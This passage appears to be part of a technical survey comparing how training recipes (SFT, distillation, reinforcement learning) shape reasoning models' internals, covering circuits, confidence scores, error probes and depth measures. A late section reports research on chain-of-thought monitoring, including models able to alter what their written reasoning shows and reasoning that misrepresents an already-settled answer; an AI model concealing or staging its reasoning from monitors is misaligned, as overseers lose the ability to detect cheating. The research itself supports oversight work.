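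$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z_u-z'_u)\cdot \bar g_v,$$

where $\bar g_v$ is the average sensitivity of the output to the input of $v$. The connections with the highest scores form a circuit. A head counts as new if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with SFT, many new heads appeared, about half of them within 100 steps, and most stayed. DeepSeek's distilled models also had many new heads. GRPO on the same dataset produced only a few, which came and went as the reward rose and fell. But GRPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct activated many more heads after step 500, closer to the pattern from SFT. The starting model therefore affects how widely reinforcement learning changes the circuit. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama needed broader changes because it was weaker at mathematics.

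The evidence on whether the new heads do the reasoning is mixed. Disabling several of them in DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model lowered its AIME 2025 score from 26.6% to 16.6%, a drop of three questions. In the distilled 7B model, disabling such heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%, a gain of four questions.

The two prompts differ only in their opening words, so some heads may be in the circuit because they help the model start in its usual style. New heads also don't necessarily come from training. Qwen3-8B uses many more heads when its long reasoning is off than when it is on, although its weights are the same in both modes.

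### A model of the change itself

The crosscoder learns what the models have in common as well as what differs, and researchers must decide afterwards which features count as specific to one model. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model only the difference. They take a trained model and replace each of its feed-forward blocks with the base model's block plus a small network $T$, the adapter:

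$$\mathrm{MLP}_{trained}(h)\approx \mathrm{MLP}_{base}(h)+T(h).$$

Here $h$ is the block's input. As in a sparse autoencoder, only a few of the adapter's features are active at once, and each feature represents part of the change between the two models. The attention layers stay as they are in the trained model.

Hu and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the distilled model that DeepSeek trained from it. A language model sorted the adapter's features and classed about 48% as general language, 37% as technical content in mathematics, science and code, and 9% as distinctive reasoning behaviour. Removing the reasoning features shortened answers by 4,422 tokens from an average of 7,216 and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Removing the general language features shortened them by 2,240 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Much of what distillation changed therefore lies outside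 the visible reasoning style but still affects accuracy.

About 2.5% of the adapter's features account for most of the model's use of "wait". In one AIME problem, the model correctly reached 70 and then wrote "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced what contributed to that word and found features that promote hesitation. Those features relied mainly on the base model's representations and on features that respond to the prompt's formatting. None of the adapter features in the trace checked the answer, although the base model's own blocks may have done so.

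Removing these features from the adapter cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of the answers. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. So even a habit learned through distillation seems to depend heavily on what the base model already computes. This result fits poorly with a strict division in which distillation installs new procedures and reinforcement learning only changes when the model uses old ones.

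An adapter on Qwen2.5-32B's feed-forward blocks nearly matched QwQ-32B's accuracy, whereas the hybrid of the same two models recovered only 20% of the gap. The adapter had about a million features and kept QwQ's attention layers, while the hybrid used at most 15 directions. The hybrid's low recovery may therefore mean that training changed many small things rather than adding new kinds of reasoning. Hu and colleagues don't explain the changes to attention. Those changes had little effect on their own, since QwQ with the base model's feed-forward blocks and no adapter showed little sign of its long reasoning.

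### The teacher's text or the training objective

Across the studies, reinforcement learning on Qwen models usually changes the network less than SFT on a teacher's answers, but the studies do not show that the objective is the reason. The training text also differed, since SFT used text from another model and reinforcement learning used the model's own. Copying a teacher raises the probability of many tokens that are unlikely under the base model, which could change the activations more under any objective.

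The training settings also differed. Shi and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times as high for SFT as for reinforcement learning. In the nine-pair comparison, DeepSeek's distilled models were trained on a much larger and broader dataset than Open-Reasoner-Zero was.

Huan and colleagues did two SFT runs with the same questions, teacher and objective, one on direct answers and the other on long reasoning. On tasks that need little reasoning, training on direct answers shifted the model's activations three times as far, which shows how much the training text alone can matter. On mathematics, the two runs shifted activations by similar amounts and GRPO shifted them much less, so the type of answer does not explain GRPO's smaller shift. The remaining possible explanations are the objective, the learning rate and the use of the model's own text.

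SFT on answers from an RL-trained version of the same base model would help separate the effect of the text's source from that of the objective or training settings. Kim and colleagues trained such a student, and it nearly matched the accuracy of its RL-trained teacher. If the student's activations had also moved about as far from the base model's as the teacher's had, the source of the text would explain most of the difference between SFT and RL. A much larger shift in the student would point to the objective or the training settings.

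## Whether confidence, probes and depth measures mean the same in differently trained models

Researchers often treat a model's confidence, its layer-by-layer predictions or a probe's output as evidence of how well the model is reasoning. Comparing two models this way assumes that the signal measures the same thing in both. But training affects what a model writes, which prompts resemble its training data and the activations behind each token, so a signal can differ between two models that reason equally well.

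### How often reasoning changes the answer

One measure of confidence is the probability a model gives to its own answer. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can interrupt the model after any step, ask for an answer and read off the probability of each option. If the model ends up choosing $A$ after reasoning steps $r_1, \ldots, r_N$ on question $q$, its confidence after step $i$ is

$$c_i = \pi_\theta(A \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_i),$$

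counting only the probability on the listed options. The first value, $c_0$, is its confidence before any reasoning.

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured how often eight models changed their first answer after reasoning. They used common-sense questions, law-school admission problems and graduate-level science questions. Three of DeepSeek's distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases on average, compared with 25% for three ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for two models trained with reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. When these two changed an answer, they corrected a mistake more often than the instruction-tuned models did.

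The distilled models' confidence rose during the reasoning, often with a sharp jump near the end. Qwen3-32B's confidence stayed mostly flat, except on the science questions, and QwQ-32B's changed more, even when its answer stayed the same. This suggests that distilled models need their written reasoning, while models trained with reinforcement learning often use it to justify an answer they already had.

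The training recipes complicate that reading. Qwen3-32B was trained to answer without reasoning, since its later SFT stage included direct answers. DeepSeek's distilled models learned mostly from long traces, so a request for an immediate answer may have been unfamiliar to them. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the distilled models' first answers were much more uncertain. If a model guesses at random, its guess will differ from its later answer 75% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two. A 65% rate of changed answers is close to what nearly random first answers would produce.

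Model size differs too. Two of the three distilled models have 7B or 8B parameters, while both models trained with reinforcement learning have 32B.

Rising confidence doesn't show that the written reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and examined cases where the model switched to that option. In the smaller distilled models, confidence in the suggested option grew during the reasoning even when the text never mentioned relying on the cue. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, confidence in that option was high from the start even when the text explicitly mentioned relying on the cue.

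### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Confidence can also come from the model's probabilities for each next token, which works for any kind of question. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, take the $k$ most probable tokens at position $t$ and compute

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in \text{top } k} \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x_{<t}).$$

The score is high when one token has most of the probability, because the other $k-1$ tokens then have very low probabilities. With $k = 5$, one probability of 0.96 and four of 0.01 give a score of 3.69, while five of 0.2 give 1.61.

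One study trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems: one with SFT on correct traces from DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, one with on-policy distillation from the same teacher, and one with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. This isolates the effect of the recipe better than comparing released models, which usually also differ in base model and data, but it covers only one run of each recipe.

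The researchers tested three uses of confidence. Before the model reasoned, they checked whether its confidence in the first token was higher on problems it could solve. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsolved one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. While the model reasoned, they stopped an answer when its average confidence over a window of recent tokens fell below a threshold. After the model finished, they compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among the most confident 10% of answers.

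| Training | Before: average AUROC | During: AIME 2025 accuracy with all tokens, then 30% of them | After: majority vote, then vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.594 | not reported | 46.2%, 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 15.1%, 23.7% | 59.8%, 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 18.8%, 21.7% | 57.4%, 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 18.5%, 23.5% | 58.5%, 53.5% |

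Distillation gave the best ranking of problems in advance, SFT gave the clearest benefit from early stopping on competition problems, and only reinforcement learning gave confidence scores that clearly improved the vote. The voting columns show averages over four tests. The gain from reinforcement learning on AIME 2025, from 29.3% to 40.7%, is between three and four questions, but accuracy also rose by 3.5 points on MATH500's 500 questions.

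On MATH500, the reinforcement learning model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.255, meaning it was usually more confident on problems it failed than on those it solved. Li and colleagues describe this model as poor at judging difficulty in advance, but its confidence is still informative, since reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.745, slightly above the distilled model's 0.734. The measure covers only the first token of the answer, and reinforcement learning may have changed how the model opens its answers to easy and hard problems. A confidence threshold chosen on the distilled model would select the wrong problems on the reinforcement learning model.

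How well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones also depends on where in the answer a tester measures it. After SFT, correct answers had higher confidence than wrong ones by a fairly steady margin throughout. After reinforcement learning, confidence was of little use at first and became useful once the model had committed to an approach. After on-policy distillation, confidence was useful early in the answer, but later in the answer it could be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. Averaging confidence over a whole answer therefore mixes useful and misleading parts.

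When Li and colleagues used only the stretch that worked for each model, the reinforcement learning model's voting accuracy rose to 63.5%, 6.1 points above its plain majority vote. The SFT and distilled models still did worse than with a plain majority vote, although early stopping improved by up to 4.3 points for the distilled model. The useful stretch differs between models, so it has to be found again after each training run.

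### What a probe for errors detects

A probe can find information in activations that the output probabilities don't show. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict whether an answer would be wrong. From the activations $h$ at the last token of the reasoning, it computes

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and training sets the weights $w$ and $b$. They fitted the probe on 100 MATH-500 problems, choosing the best layer for each model, and tested it on 200 others.

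The AUROC was 0.852 for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model and ranged from 0.724 to 0.956 for four ordinary Qwen and Llama models. The ordinary models differ from each other more than the distilled model differs from their average, so these figures show no clear effect of distillation.

The probe could detect the mistake before it was visible. It scored 0.787 on Qwen2.5-3B after the first reasoning step, while a classifier given the text of that step scored 0.59. On the distilled model, the probe's first-step score was 0.686. When prompted to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 4.55 for wrong answers and 4.87 for correct ones.

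A probe can reach a high AUROC just by recognising hard problems. To check for this, Yuan and colleagues compared the probe's scores for right and wrong sampled answers to the same problem. Wrong answers scored 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations higher than right ones in three of the four ordinary models, but only 0.13 higher in the fourth, Qwen2.5-14B. In the distilled model, wrong answers scored slightly lower than right ones. Only 14 problems had both kinds of answer, so this could be chance, but the distilled model's AUROC of 0.852 may largely reflect the difficulty of the problems. If so, the same AUROC could reflect error detection in one model and difficulty detection in another.

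The researchers then tried to use the signal to correct Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B:

- They subtracted the probe's error direction from the activations while the model wrote. Accuracy rose by at most 3 points for the 3B model and 4 for the 7B model, and the strongest setting cost the 3B model 6 points.
- They drew 12 answers and kept the one with the lowest error score. The 3B model got 62% right this way, against 75% with a majority vote. At least one of the 12 answers was correct for 88% of problems.
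- They asked the model to try again when the probe predicted an error, which brought no gain. Even when they asked only after real errors, accuracy rose by just 1 point.
- They copied activations from a correct answer into a new attempt. Replacing the activations lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of old and new lowered it to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. A probe finds a direction in the model's activations that correlates with errors, but moving the activations along that direction doesn't correct the calculation that went wrong. A new attempt by the same model may fail for the same reason.

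The copying experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Activations depend on all the preceding text, so those copied from a different answer may disrupt the output whether or not they contain a usable error signal. The percentages also suggest small samples of about 23 problems for the 3B model and 15 for the 7B model. Subtracting the error direction in this experiment raised the 7B model from 33% to 47%, which would be a difference of two problems.

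They also say that reinforcement learning does not remove the gap between detecting errors and correcting them. Their experiments don't test this, because they attempted correction only with the two ordinary Qwen models, and DeepSeek trained the distilled 7B model with SFT alone.

### Confident about the question or about the answer

Calibration is a stricter standard than ranking. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. The usual measure sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

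$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang et al., 2026) compares the confidence that two reasoning models state in words with a probe, fitted on trivia questions, that reads activations just before the answer. On other trivia questions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.178, compared with 0.015 for the probe. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions of which the model got only 6.6% right, the ECE was 0.661 for stated confidence and 0.075 for the probe. The model stated high confidence in answers that were nearly always wrong, even though its activations contained a much better calibrated estimate.

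The probe mostly identified which questions the model could answer, not which of its answers were right. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Mistral's reasoning model Ministral-3-8B. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as a majority vote. On MATH-500 the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities no longer matched the actual success rates.

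This distinction may explain part of what Li and colleagues found. A vote needs a signal that ranks answers to the same question. If confidence after SFT mainly separates easy questions from hard ones, it could help with early stopping and still make the vote worse.

Xi and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. But Qwen3-14B had no reinforcement learning of its own. It may have learned the overconfidence from its teacher models, which were trained with reinforcement learning.

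### Answers a probe can read early

A model may settle on an answer long before its text shows one. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in three ways. A probe predicted the model's final answer from its activations so far, a prompt forced the model to answer early, and a second language model read the text and reported whether it pointed to an answer. The usual probe, which reads one token at a time, performed near chance. The successful probe learned how to weight the earlier tokens.

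One study tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of general knowledge questions, and on harder science questions from GPQA-Diamond. On the general questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the text reader caught up later. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. For R1, the probe's and the text reader's rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on the general questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss, they differed by 0.435 on the general questions and 0.227 on the science questions.

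Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on general questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. Some of the text still reflected real uncertainty. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps in answers where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in other answers. But these steps did not reliably occur near changes in the probe's confidence.

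On the general questions, the probe could decode the answer early in the full R1 but only late in its distilled versions. Boppana and colleagues link this to size, since a larger model can answer more questions without working through them. However, the 7B, 14B and 32B versions had similar curves, all very different from the full model's. The full R1 has 671B parameters, but it also has a different base model and was trained with reinforcement learning, and any of these could explain the difference.

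Their results also raise doubt about the 65% figure for changed answers. In the distilled models, the probe became more accurate during the reasoning while forced answers hardly improved, so forcing an answer may miss what a distilled model has already worked out. If so, some of the late changes that Lewis-Lim and colleagues observed come from forcing the answers.

### Three models built on Qwen2.5-32B

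Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, also forced early answers, but checked whether the correct answer was already in the text. Let $a(r)$ be the accuracy when the model sees only the first fraction $r$ of its reasoning. Let $g(r)$ be the share of those correct answers that already appear in the visible part. They define a latent reasoning score, meant to capture answers the model works out without writing them down:

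$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1-g(r)\big)\,dr.$$

Three of the models they tested come from Qwen2.5-32B: Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, DeepSeek's distilled version, and Nvidia's Nemotron-32B. The table gives results in English, averaged over all cut-off points.

| Test | Model | Accuracy, average of $a$ | Answer already written, average of $g$ | LRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School problems (MGSM) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
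| School problems (MGSM) | R1-Distill 32B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| School problems (MGSM) | Nemotron-32B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | R1-Distill 32B | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Nemotron-32B | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Nemotron has by far the lowest score on the school problems, although it is the most accurate model. It often writes the correct answer in the first 20% of its steps and then keeps checking. The score gives no credit for a correct answer once it is in the text, so a model that writes its answers early can't score high, even if it could have worked them out silently. Here the score reflects how early a model writes its answers as much as its ability to work them out silently. The cut-offs are also fractions of each model's own reasoning, so the first 20% of a long chain may contain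 more working than the whole of a short one.

Liu and colleagues describe Nemotron as trained with reinforcement learning and treat the contrast as a difference in training methods. But at least one of Nvidia's Nemotron reasoning models, the 7B version in which Kou and colleagues counted uses of "wait", was trained on written traces with SFT. Liu and colleagues' description therefore needs checking before anyone attributes Nemotron's early answers to reinforcement learning.

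Some early answers may come from memory. Liu and colleagues took school problems that the distilled 32B model could solve without any reasoning and changed one number in each. Within ten attempts, the model produced the old answer to 32% of the English problems without reasoning and 20% with reasoning. The old answer was still correct for about 10% of the edited problems across languages, so these figures somewhat overstate memorisation.

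### The deep-thinking ratio

Depth measures look at how a prediction develops from layer to layer within a single token. The best-known technique, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix $W_U$ to the activations $h_{t,l}$ of each layer $l$ at token $t$, as if that layer were the last:

$$p_{t,l} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_{t,l}).$$

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use this to measure how hard a model is thinking. They compare each layer's prediction with that of the last layer, $L$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

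$$D_{t,l} = H\!\left(\frac{p_{t,L}+p_{t,l}}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,L}) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,l}),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With logarithms to base 2, $D$ runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no token in common. The settling layer is the first at which the divergence is no larger than a threshold $g$:

$$c_t = \min\{\,l : D_{t,l} \le g\,\}.$$

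A token counts as deep-thinking if it settles in the last part of the network, which a fraction $\rho$ defines. The deep-thinking ratio of an answer with $T$ tokens is the share of such tokens:

$$\mathrm{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{\,t : c_t \ge \lceil \rho L \rceil\,\}\big|.$$

Chen and colleagues set $g = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.85$. In a model with 36 layers, $0.85 \times 36 = 30.6$, which rounds up to 31, so tokens that settle in layers 31 to 36 count as deep-thinking. Suppose the last layer gives "13" a probability of 0.9 and "12" a probability of 0.1. At layer 30 the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, and the divergence from the last layer is 0.53. At layer 31 they are 0.2 and 0.8, and the divergence falls to 0.40. If the divergence was also above 0.5 at all earlier layers, the token settles at layer 31 and counts as deep-thinking. If 150 of the 1,000 tokens in an answer are deep-thinking, the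 answer's ratio is 0.15.

The example also shows that a layer can count as settled while it still gives the wrong token the highest probability. Only the first crossing of the threshold matters, so a token whose prediction comes close to the final one at layer 10, moves away and returns at layer 34 counts as shallow. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.8 would start the deep part at layer 29 and could only raise the ratio. Chen and colleagues describe a lower $\rho$ as the stricter setting, which contradicts their formula.

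The ratio of deep-thinking tokens to all tokens depends on both wording and calculation. In an example from gpt-oss-120b, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late. A training recipe that makes answers wordier can therefore lower the ratio without changing how the model calculates. For example, if 200 of an answer's 1,000 tokens are deep-thinking tokens, and training adds 1,000 tokens of commentary that include only 50 more, the ratio drops from 20% to 12.5%.

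Changes near the output can also distort the measure, because it compares every layer with the last one. Du and colleagues found the largest feature changes from GRPO close to the output. Such changes could make all the earlier layers look further from the final prediction, even if those layers work as before.

### How averaging inflates a correlation

Chen and colleagues tested the ratio on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and on DeepSeek's distilled 70B model and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They sampled 25 answers to each question in four tests. For each model and test, they sorted the answers into five equal groups by ratio and correlated the groups' average ratios with their accuracies. The correlation averaged 0.687 over all 32 combinations, compared with 0.605 for the best measure of confidence and −0.594 for answer length, so shorter answers tended to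 be more accurate.

Some of the correlations have the opposite sign from the average. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a higher ratio went with better answers on AIME 2025 (correlation 0.855) but worse answers on AIME 2024 (−0.657). For gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.373 at low effort, 0.161 at medium and 0.610 at high. The weights are identical at all three levels, so the relationship can change without any further training.

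Correlating five averages also makes a weak relationship look strong. Suppose accuracy in the five groups is 70%, 71%, 72%, 73% and 74%, and the groups' ratios are evenly spaced. The five points lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1, but across individual answers the correlation between group and correctness is about 0.03. If accuracy rose from 50% to 90% in equal steps, the correlation of the averages would still be 1, while the correlation across individual answers would be about 0.31. Averaging removes the differences between answers within each group, which matter when judging a single answer.

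With only five points, a correlation of 0.687 or stronger in either direction would also turn up by chance about 20% of the time if the ratio and accuracy were unrelated. Of the 32 correlations, 30 are positive, which is better evidence of a real relationship than the size of any one of them, although the 32 are not independent because they share questions and models.

The groups combine answers to different questions, so the ratio may partly track difficulty, as the error probes seem to. Chen and colleagues' selection method avoids this by ranking answers to the same question. It draws 48 answers, keeps the half with the highest ratios in their first 50 tokens and takes a majority vote. For gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, this gave 94.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, with about half the compute. A vote among 24 randomly chosen answers would also halve the compute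 and might lose little accuracy. It is also odd that a measure of thinking effort works from the first 50 tokens, before the model has done much of its reasoning.

All the models in this study already wrote long reasoning, so the results don't show whether the ratio means the same thing in a zero RL model, a distilled model and their common base.

### How recipes affect what a monitor can read

Developers also monitor a model's written chain of thought, using a second model or a person to read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Monitorability is how well the monitor can tell from the text what is driving the model's behaviour. A common test is to put a hint in the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer.

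*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduced a score for such tests. The score is the share of influenced answers the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other answers it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 70% scores 0.56, while one that flags every answer scores 0 because it clears none.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked this score in Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model over 800 steps of GRPO. Both models had already learned long reasoning from examples. The training rewarded only correct answers and format, so any improvement in monitorability was a side effect. The table averages both models over tests of science, code and general knowledge.

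| Training questions | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The type of training question mattered a good deal. Instruction-following tasks, which set requirements such as format or length, helped most in the early steps. Adding 600 steps of these tasks after 600 steps on the other three types gave the highest scores, 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the distilled model. Training on science questions made Qwen3-4B slightly harder to monitor on science itself. Accuracy and monitorability did not reliably rise together, and on some tests they moved in opposite directions.

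The contrast between early and late training comes partly from how the gains are defined. The early gain is the highest value reached in the first 300 steps, and the later gain starts from that peak. If scores fluctuated around a constant level, the early gain would still tend to be positive and the later one smaller.

Xiong and colleagues link the improvement to less varied answers and more attention to the prompt, not to answers depending more on the written reasoning. The hints are in the prompt, so a model that attends to it more may mention them more often. Its reasoning would then be easier to monitor for hints, but not necessarily for other influences.

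Pretraining affects monitoring in a different way, because a monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied monitorability indirectly, through how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and through its controllability, which is how well it can change what its reasoning shows when told to. Base models that predict text better (those with lower perplexity) were more capable without written reasoning, as were models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. The team expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve, though it calls both measures imperfect.

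The finding on perplexity means that two models with the same later training can differ in how much their written reasoning reveals. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gives further evidence for the link and asks leading developers to publish the same comparison for their own models. Shen and colleagues found that models with lower pretraining loss also tend to be more accurate after reinforcement learning. The base models that respond best to reasoning training may therefore also need to write out the least reasoning.

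The evidence on reinforcement learning is less consistent. OpenAI reported in an earlier post that controllability falls quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning, and rises somewhat with model size. Both findings can be true if the effect depends on the model or the training tasks, as it did for monitorability in the GRPO runs.

Developers may also be able to train for readable reasoning directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor's verdict. This stage improved monitorability in three models that had been deliberately trained to produce less readable reasoning. It also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses from models without that earlier training.

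## How to compare internal signals without mistaking the recipe for the reasoning

If a probe or a confidence score behaves differently in two models, the cause may be their training data, prompt format or writing style rather than how they reason. Several recent studies either confused one of these factors with reasoning or ran a control that exposes the confusion, and they suggest how to make a fairer comparison.

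### Checking what each model learned from

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how strongly a model's written reasoning determines its answer. They corrupted one step of a correct solution, cut the text off there and had the model continue. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the error to a wrong answer in 65.5% of cases, Gemma-2-9B-IT in 40.9% and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in 16.8%. Jia and Mu call the distilled model "RL-trained" and say reinforcement learning gave it a habit of checking its own work.

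That label is wrong because DeepSeek trained the model with SFT alone, as Yamaguchi and colleagues and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) both state. Any such habit came from imitating the text of a model trained with reinforcement learning. *ChatAD* (2026) makes a similar mistake when it describes the 7B model as enhanced by DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

The test also treated the distilled model differently, because Jia and Mu corrupted steps in the reply that this model writes after its long chain of thought. If the chain stayed in the prompt, the model could look up the right result there. The model also solved only 38.5% of GSM8K's school-level problems in their setup, while DeepSeek's much smaller 1.5B model scored 83.9% on the harder MATH-500 in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. A score that low suggests a problem with the prompt, the sampling or the answer extraction. Jia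 and Mu always took the most probable token, a setting that DeepSeek avoids.

Qwen3-8B is easy to mislabel because Alibaba's report includes a reinforcement learning run on it, although the released model had only distillation. Its score of 76.0% on AIME 2024 fits this, since it is much closer to the distillation run's result than to the reinforcement learning run's. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to "Qwen3-8B" and describes this as training without SFT. If the starting point was the released model rather than Qwen3-8B-Base, it had already learned from its teachers' answers. A comparison should therefore name the exact checkpoint and take its recipe from the developer's report.

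Labels for behaviour need the same care. Jia and Mu first sorted the continuations with a rule that treated words such as "wait" and "actually" as self-correction. A probe on Gemma's activations matched these labels 99.9% of the time. After a language model relabelled the unclear cases, the same kind of probe on the same activations matched the new labels only 75.0% of the time. Some of the inserted errors contained the rule's keywords, so the first probe had partly learned to recognise the type of insertion.

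The new labels depended on the judge's prompt. Across four versions of it, the share of continuations that the judge classed as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The label for whether the error led to a wrong answer was much more stable, and two human annotators agreed with it in 96.2% of cases. A keyword rule is especially risky for comparing recipes, because zero RL models can check their work without writing "wait".

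### Choosing what to compare a model with

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, asked whether models write more on problems that take people longer. They compared DeepSeek-R1, its six distilled students and six instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models. The correlation between reasoning length and human reaction time averaged 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for the students and 0.53 for the instruction-tuned models.

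Hu and colleagues had a good reason to compare the distilled models with instruction-tuned ones. Distillation teaches a base model to follow instructions as well as to reason at length, so a comparison with the raw base model would mix the two effects. But they also call the instruction-tuned models "pre-distillation baselines" and conclude that distillation made the students worse than they had been. Only the 70B student started from an instruction-tuned model. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its supposed baseline is another model that Alibaba trained from the same base. The gap between 0.34 and 0.53 shows that two kinds of later training lead to different behaviour. To find out what distillation took away, the researchers would also have to test the base models.

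The paper attributes R1's high correlation to reinforcement learning, but R1 is also almost ten times the size of the largest student. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model with the same base as R1, is a closer comparison. Its correlation was 0.56, so most of R1's lead over the students may have little to do with reinforcement learning.

Comparing models that share a base model removes only some of these problems. In ReJump, Zeng and colleagues turned each chain of thought into a tree of partial solutions and recorded how the model moved around it. QwQ-32B explored and verified more than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, although both come from Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers warn that the comparison is "not strictly controlled", because the training data and the length of training may differ greatly. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning, because QwQ-32B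 had a cold start before its reinforcement learning.

One model per recipe is too few for a comparison. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, with a distilled model built on the same base, and finds DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B more accurate. DeepSeek compared its own two models from that base and found the distilled one more accurate.

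### Signals that follow the form of the text

A probe can reach perfect accuracy by detecting which benchmark a question came from. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish questions that require deduction, generalising from examples, or finding the best explanation. They used 250 questions of each kind, with a different benchmark for each. At layer 32 of 40, the probe classified every question correctly. The researchers then removed whatever a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

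The fall was largely a result of the design. Each benchmark had only one kind of reasoning, so removing the benchmark also removed the label. The result shows that the original 100% is no evidence of separate reasoning modes, but it leaves open whether the model has them. Testing that would require all three kinds of question from every benchmark. A probe trained to tell distilled models from zero RL models has the same problem when each group has its own prompt template.

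Sahoo and colleagues also pushed the activations from one kind of reasoning towards another, then repeated the test with equally strong pushes in 20 random directions. Their p-value of 0.286 means that five of the 20 random directions had at least as large an effect as the chosen one. Without that control, any change in the output could have looked like evidence for a reasoning direction.

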